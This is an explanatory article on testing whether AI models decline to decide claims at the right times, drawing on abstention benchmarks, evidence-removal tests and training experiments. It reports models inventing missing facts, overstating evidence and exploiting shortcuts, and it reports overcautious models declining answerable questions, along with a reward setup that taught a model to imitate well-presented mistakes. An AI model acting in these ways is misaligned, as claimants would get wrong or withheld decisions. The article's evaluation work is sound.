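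A majority vote among human experts also discards information. Suppose five adjusters read the file on a fallen ceiling. Three say the storm caused the damage, and two say the evidence does not settle the cause. If "storm" becomes the official answer, declining counts as over-abstention. The evaluator could instead average the system's scores against each adjuster. At a target of 0.75, ruling "storm" earns three points and loses six, an average of −0.6, so declining is better. At 0.50, it earns three and loses two, an average of 0.2, so ruling is better. The adjusters should discuss the file before the system is scored, in case one of them overlooked a page.

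The evaluator must also decide how to treat lucky guesses. A storm may have brought the ceiling down even though nothing in the file shows it. A system that pays that claim is right about the ceiling but has ruled without evidence, and it will probably be wrong about the next such claim. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also report a stricter accuracy figure, which counts a correct verdict only if the system reached it without forbidden shortcuts. This figure was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower than ordinary accuracy.

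Wrong labels distort scores more when the penalty for errors is higher. Suppose one of the three answers marked as B's errors was right and the insurer's old decision was wrong. Correcting the label raises B's score by two points at a target of 0.50, but by ten at 0.90. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, that found errors in about 6.5 percent of all questions and in 57 percent of those on virology.

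Scoring can also go wrong when a system replies in ordinary prose, because someone has to decide whether "the damage may be consistent with a storm" is a ruling. Kirichenko and colleagues used an AI model to make this judgment, and it was right about 88 percent of the time on a sample that people had checked. A claims system can avoid the problem with a separate output for declining. A crash or a blank reply should not count as declining.

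### Following up the declined cases

Like selective risk, all these scores leave out what happens to a case after the system declines it. B would get the same score whether adjusters decided 27 of its 30 declined claims correctly or the insurer let all 30 be denied by default, including 20 valid ones. Six of the 100 claimants would get a wrong outcome in the first case and 23 in the second, compared with 15 under System A.

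The insurer should record the final decision on each claim the system declined to rule on, how long that decision took, whether the claimant gave up, and what any new evidence showed. Claimants who appeal are not typical, so the insurer should also fully investigate a random sample of these claims, including some that nobody pursued.

It should also store the ruling the software would have made on each declined claim. If A and B are the same software with different thresholds, those rulings would be right on 18 of the 30 declined claims, or 60 percent, so declining the claims as a group was reasonable at a target of 0.75. If the rulings were right on 28 of the 30, the threshold would be too strict.

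Stored rulings can also help explain why a system declines one group more often. Ravikumar recommends reporting the share of cases declined and the accuracy of the rulings for each group, using cases of similar difficulty. In the earlier example of English and Spanish claims, stored rulings would be right on 80 percent of the declined Spanish claims but only half of the declined English ones, so most of the Spanish speakers in the queue waited for a review they did not need.

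## Testing whether an AI model declines in the right cases

All of these scores depend on the test cases. One model may decline because the evidence in the file is insufficient, while another may decline whenever the file is short or the claim is of a kind that usually stays unresolved. To tell them apart, an insurer has to change the evidence and check whether the model's decision changes.

### From too bold to too cautious

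In 2025 most models declined too rarely. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer. In one example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give its weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models more accurate on questions with an answer, but they declined 24 percent less often, on average, when they should have. They often invented the missing fact. Instructions that described when to decline helped.

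Reasoning still seems to make some newer models less likely to decline when they should. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models were worse at declining than the ordinary versions of the same models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures and instructions for a robot, and found that GPT 5.4 declined less often when it used more reasoning effort. In the same paper, six models declined 41.3 percent of the time when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6 percent of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. A model deciding insurance claims would probably have similar trouble with a policy that covers "the garage" when the house has two garages.

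Other recent models decline too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about satellite images, including a few that the evidence could not answer. Ten models each declined at least 30 of their 36 attempts at these unanswerable questions. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also declined 39 percent of its attempts at questions that required recognizing something in the images, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these recognition questions on all three attempts, though Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

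*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions that they could decline to answer. How often a model declined depended mostly on which model it was, and only slightly on whether it should have declined. When the right answer was among the options, the models declined between 0 and 63 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, each model declined only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points more often.

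### Test 1: cases that investigators left open

An insurer can take old claims that its investigators closed as "cause undetermined", mix them with claims the investigators solved, remove the conclusions and have the model investigate. Each claim is then labelled as solved or undetermined by professionals who worked on the whole case, rather than by a researcher who deleted a paragraph to make it unsolvable.

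Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, built such a test from official reports on accidents and vehicle defects. The model receives a question, a short summary, the first few pieces of evidence and a list of neutral titles for the rest. It requests evidence over up to 15 turns, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and names what is missing. The main test had 64 cases, including 41 in which the official investigators had not found a cause.

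In one case, a small plane failed to climb on two takeoffs and hit trees on the third. A test after the accident found one weak engine cylinder, but nobody supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the loss of power and wrote that its precise cause could not be determined, but still closed the case.

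Gemini named the right cause in 84 percent of all cases and closed all 23 that it should have closed. It also closed 17 of the 41 undetermined cases. An AI grader, GPT-6 Sol, judged that 91 percent of Gemini's answers stated as fact something the evidence only suggested. A second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, put that share at 55 percent. The count of wrongly closed cases is much more reliable because it doesn't depend on a grader.

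Accident investigators may require stronger proof than the civil court standard of "more likely than not", so an insurer should build the test from claims its own staff decided under the standard of proof the software has to apply.

### How a model can pass without reading the evidence

The cases came from three kinds of source. Transport and chemical-safety boards had usually found a cause, but the American aviation and vehicle-defect investigations in the collection usually had not.

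| Source | Cause found | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Safety boards | 18 | 5 |
| Aviation investigations | 3 | 18 |
| Vehicle-defect investigations | 2 | 18 |

A rule that uses only the name of the source, closing every board case and leaving all others open, gets 18 of the 23 solved cases right (78.3 percent) and 36 of the 41 undetermined ones (87.8 percent). Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two percentages, is 83.0 percent, higher than Gemini's 79.3 percent.

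An insurer's old claims will contain similar shortcuts. If most claims about leaking pipes ended as undetermined, a model can score well by declining to rule whenever a claim contains the word "pipe". To control for differences between sources, Bi and colleagues also calculate balanced accuracy within each source and average the results. A rule based only on the source then scores exactly 50 percent, and Gemini scores 77.0 percent. Gemini's figure is rough because two of the sources had only two or three solved cases. On board cases alone, Gemini scored 70.0 percent.

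### Test 2: removing the evidence

A more direct test varies the evidence within a single case. The tester makes two copies of a solved case. The first copy omits every item that the conclusion depends on. The second, the control, omits the same number of other items. For the fallen ceiling, the first copy might omit the surveyor's report and the weather record, and the control might omit the paint receipt and a letter about parking.

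A model that follows the evidence should rule on the control and decline on the first copy. Without the control, the tester could not tell whether the model declined because the report was missing or just because the file had less in it. Both copies come from the same source, so the model can't use the source's name to decide which one to rule on.

Bi and colleagues ran this test on 23 cases. The last two rows show the small model Qwen3.5-9B after two stages of training, described below.

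| Model | Closed when other evidence was missing | Closed when the key evidence was missing | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.8% | 87.0% | −5.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 92.8% | −7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 52.2% | 26.1% | −26.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned and reinforced | 76.8% | 60.9% | −15.9 |

Gemini closed nearly every case after the key evidence was removed. Some of those decisions may have been defensible, because the key evidence was whatever GPT-6 Sol had cited in its own answer, and the rest of the file might sometimes have been enough to decide the case. The differences between models are also uncertain with only 23 cases.

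*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 claims, using two versions of a packet of passages for each claim. One version mixed the evidence that human fact-checkers had collected with passages written for other claims. The other was the same size but contained only unrelated passages, so the right response was normally to decline.

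| Model | Ruled with the evidence | Ruled without it | Correct verdicts with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 | 43 | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 | 21 | 156 |

The larger model mostly seems to have been more reluctant to rule, not better at telling the two versions apart. It ruled on 7 percent of the claims in the second version, compared with 14 percent for the smaller model, so a tester who ran only that version would think it safer. But it also declined far more often when the evidence was there. One claim named two men who received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet contained a report of their sentence that did not repeat their names, so the larger model declined. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had.

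Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which some models propose quotations and another model checks them. Some of the rulings made without evidence were absurd. For example, the procedure labelled the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals "refuted" because a passage about an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365.

Of the smaller model's 43 rulings, 27 matched the official verdict. The answers may have been in its training data, or a passage about a related topic may have contained something useful. An insurer has less reason to worry about memorized answers, since training data is unlikely to include information about a particular policyholder's ceiling.

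### Test 3: separate labels for conflicting and missing evidence

The third test gives the model cases with one-sided, conflicting or insufficient evidence, and offers it a label for each type. The tester counts how often the model takes a side when it should not, and how often it calls one-sided evidence conflicting.

Xu ran this test on four models newer than those in the panel that judged the face-mask claim. The middle columns show how often each model chose "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was "conflicting" or "not enough evidence".

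| Model | Took a side: conflicting evidence | Took a side: insufficient evidence | Took a side: conflicting evidence, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 9% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 29% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20% | 59% |

The usual instructions strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label by listing four situations that called for it and giving three worked examples. When Xu only named and briefly explained the four labels, every model took a side on about six in ten conflicting claims. An insurer should therefore run the test with the exact instructions it will use for real claims.

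Xu also checked whether the models had missed the conflict in the evidence. In a new conversation, Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence and asked whether the evidence both supported and contradicted the claim, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both for 29 of the 44 claims with conflicting evidence on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. On claims where they had been right to take a side, they reported a conflict only 8 and 12 percent of the time, respectively. These two models could therefore usually identify the conflict when asked, but they had still taken a side. The other two models failed checks that Xu had set in advance, so this result does not cover them.

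One way to keep a model from taking a side when the evidence conflicts is to make it list the evidence on each side before it rules. This helped three of the four models, though the side effects differed. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly labeled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. gpt-oss-120b took a side on 14 fewer conflicting claims without mislabeling any more one-sided ones. A tester who counted only the errors on conflicting claims would have thought the method worked slightly better for Terra.

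When several models vote, the tester should check the individual votes as well as the panel's verdict. In 13 of 27 cases where Xu's earlier panel wrongly took a side, one of its three models had declined to take a side and the other two had outvoted it. A rule that blocks a one-sided verdict whenever any model votes "conflicting" reduced the panel's errors on conflicting claims from 18.7 to 10.0 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on one-sided claims from 78 to 67 percent.

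The main weakness of this test is its labels. Two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims under the same written rules and agreed on only ten. One marked three claims as conflicting and the other marked two, with none in common. Twenty claims are too few to estimate an error rate for the labels, but some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings, as with the face-mask claim.

### Test 4: gaps that matter and gaps that do not

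A model that declines whenever something is missing could do well on all the tests so far. Yet a missing document often would not change the decision. If a policy pays at most $2,000 for a ceiling and the surveyor estimates the storm damage at $2,500 to $3,500, the insurer can pay $2,000 without seeing the builder's invoice.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this distinction built from 16 scoring systems that doctors use. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

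| Known about the patient | Unknown | Possible total | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke | Everything else | 2–6 | High risk |
| Aged 60, no stroke, heart failure or diabetes | Blood pressure | 0–1 | Not high risk |
| Aged 60, high blood pressure, no stroke or heart failure | Diabetes | 1–2 | Unable to determine |

The tester calculates the lowest and highest totals that the missing facts allow. The model should rule if both totals fall on the same side of the threshold and decline if they fall on opposite sides. Arithmetic determines the correct label for each case, so reviewers have little to disagree about.

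Watanabe and colleagues gave 94 such cases to eight models, testing each model only on the scoring systems it had explained correctly. When told to reason step by step, the models were right on 96 to 100 percent of the complete cases, 79 to 100 percent of the incomplete cases that could be decided, and only 36 to 73 percent of the cases that could not be decided. In 102 of the 125 wrong answers, the model had filled in a plausible value for the missing fact, as it would if it assumed that a patient had no diabetes because nobody had mentioned it.

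As in Min and colleagues' experiment, telling the models to decline when uncertain often reduced one error but increased the other. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 73 to 86 percent on the undecidable cases but fell from 81 to 62 percent on the decidable ones. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 50 to 67 percent on the undecidable cases and still got every decidable one right, so Watanabe and colleagues go too far in concluding that reducing one error inevitably increases the other. The method still applies to current models, but the percentages may not, because all eight models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

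The same pairing works for software that takes actions as well as answering questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an AI agent should complete with tasks on which it should stop. The reason to stop may appear only after the agent has started using its tools, and by then it may have done something irreversible. An insurer should therefore check when the software declined as well as whether it did, because a warning that a policy has lapsed is of little use after the claim has been paid.

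### Did the model decline, or did a rule?

Many systems check a model's replies against fixed rules and replace any that fail with "not enough information". Someone who sees only the final output will then wrongly attribute that answer to the model.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced 293 claims through a fact-checking system that used Qwen 3.5 9B and rules that could override the model's verdict. For 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted, the system returned "not enough information". In 33 of these, the model had been given all the reference evidence. The model had declined in 15 of those cases, and the rules had overridden its verdict in the other 18. The model's verdict had been right in ten of those 18.

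One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model correctly concluded in its reasoning that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. This removed a wrong verdict, but a rule that derived the verdict from the model's assessment of each passage would have correctly marked the claim as refuted.

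Another rule required an extra check whenever a claim reported what somebody had said. It wrongly applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. On the study's 100 real-world claims, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

In a separate comparison of ten models, Pavlíček and colleagues found that the rules caused only 85 of 476 needless abstentions. The version they tested did not include the rule about reported speech. The share caused by the rules therefore depends on both the model and the rules, and an insurer can measure it by recording the model's verdict before any rule changes it. If the rules cause most of the needless abstentions, switching models will do little to reduce them.

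The insurer should also run each test more than once. When the researchers repeated the main condition with identical requests, the model changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with identical instructions, and the verdicts matched on only 78 percent of claims. A test on one service may not predict how the same model behaves on another.

### Training a model to decline

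Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in two stages. In the first, fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 545 worked investigations, many of which left the case open. GPT-6 Sol had written these with access to the official conclusions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tried each case eight times. It earned a point for correctly deciding whether to close the case or leave it open, lost a point for deciding wrongly, and became more likely to repeat what had scored well.

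| Model | Solved cases closed | Undetermined cases left open | Answers that overstated the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2% | 18.7% | 97% |
| After fine-tuning | 44.9% | 93.5% | 35% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 85.4% | 38% |

Fine-tuning made the model far more careful, but the share of cases in which it named the right cause rose only from 54 to 56 percent. The model also left more than half of the solved cases open, and when it left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only 32 percent of the time. Without examples of open cases in its training, the model never left a case open.

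Reinforcement learning corrected most of the excessive caution and raised balanced accuracy from 69.2 to 83.3 percent. The researchers had used some of the test cases to choose this version of the model, so this figure may be slightly too high. It is also nearly the same as the 83.0 percent for the rule that uses only the source. The model had learned more than that rule, because its accuracy within each source rose from 60.4 to 74.1 percent. But its decisions followed the evidence less closely, with the gap in the removal test shrinking from 26 to 16 points. It also discussed alternative explanations in 17 percent of its answers, down from 38 percent.

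An earlier version of the reward, which also included an AI grader's marks for the quality of the conclusion, had a worse effect. After ten rounds of training, the model closed only 17.4 percent of the cases it should have closed, and the rate was falling towards zero. Bi and colleagues suggest that when all eight attempts had made the wrong decision, the marks still ranked them, so the model learned from the best-presented mistake. Awarding the marks only for correct decisions prevented the collapse, but balanced accuracy then rose by 3.8 points instead of 14.1.

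*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a similar drawback in models that other researchers had trained to decline. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent in one model and from 57.9 to 24.5 percent in another, largely because they declined questions that other models could answer. They were about as accurate as before on the questions they attempted, so the training had made them decline more often without making them much better at choosing when to do so.

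Training on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Abstain-R1, a small model that had learned to decline single questions, did badly in Bi and colleagues' investigations. It never stated whether the case was closed in 44 percent of its attempts, compared with 32 percent for the model it was based on. Bi and colleagues also tried their own models on unfamiliar material, including medical cases and pipeline accidents. No model was clearly better than chance at deciding when to close a case within any single field. An insurer that buys a model trained to decline should therefore repeat all four tests on its own claims.
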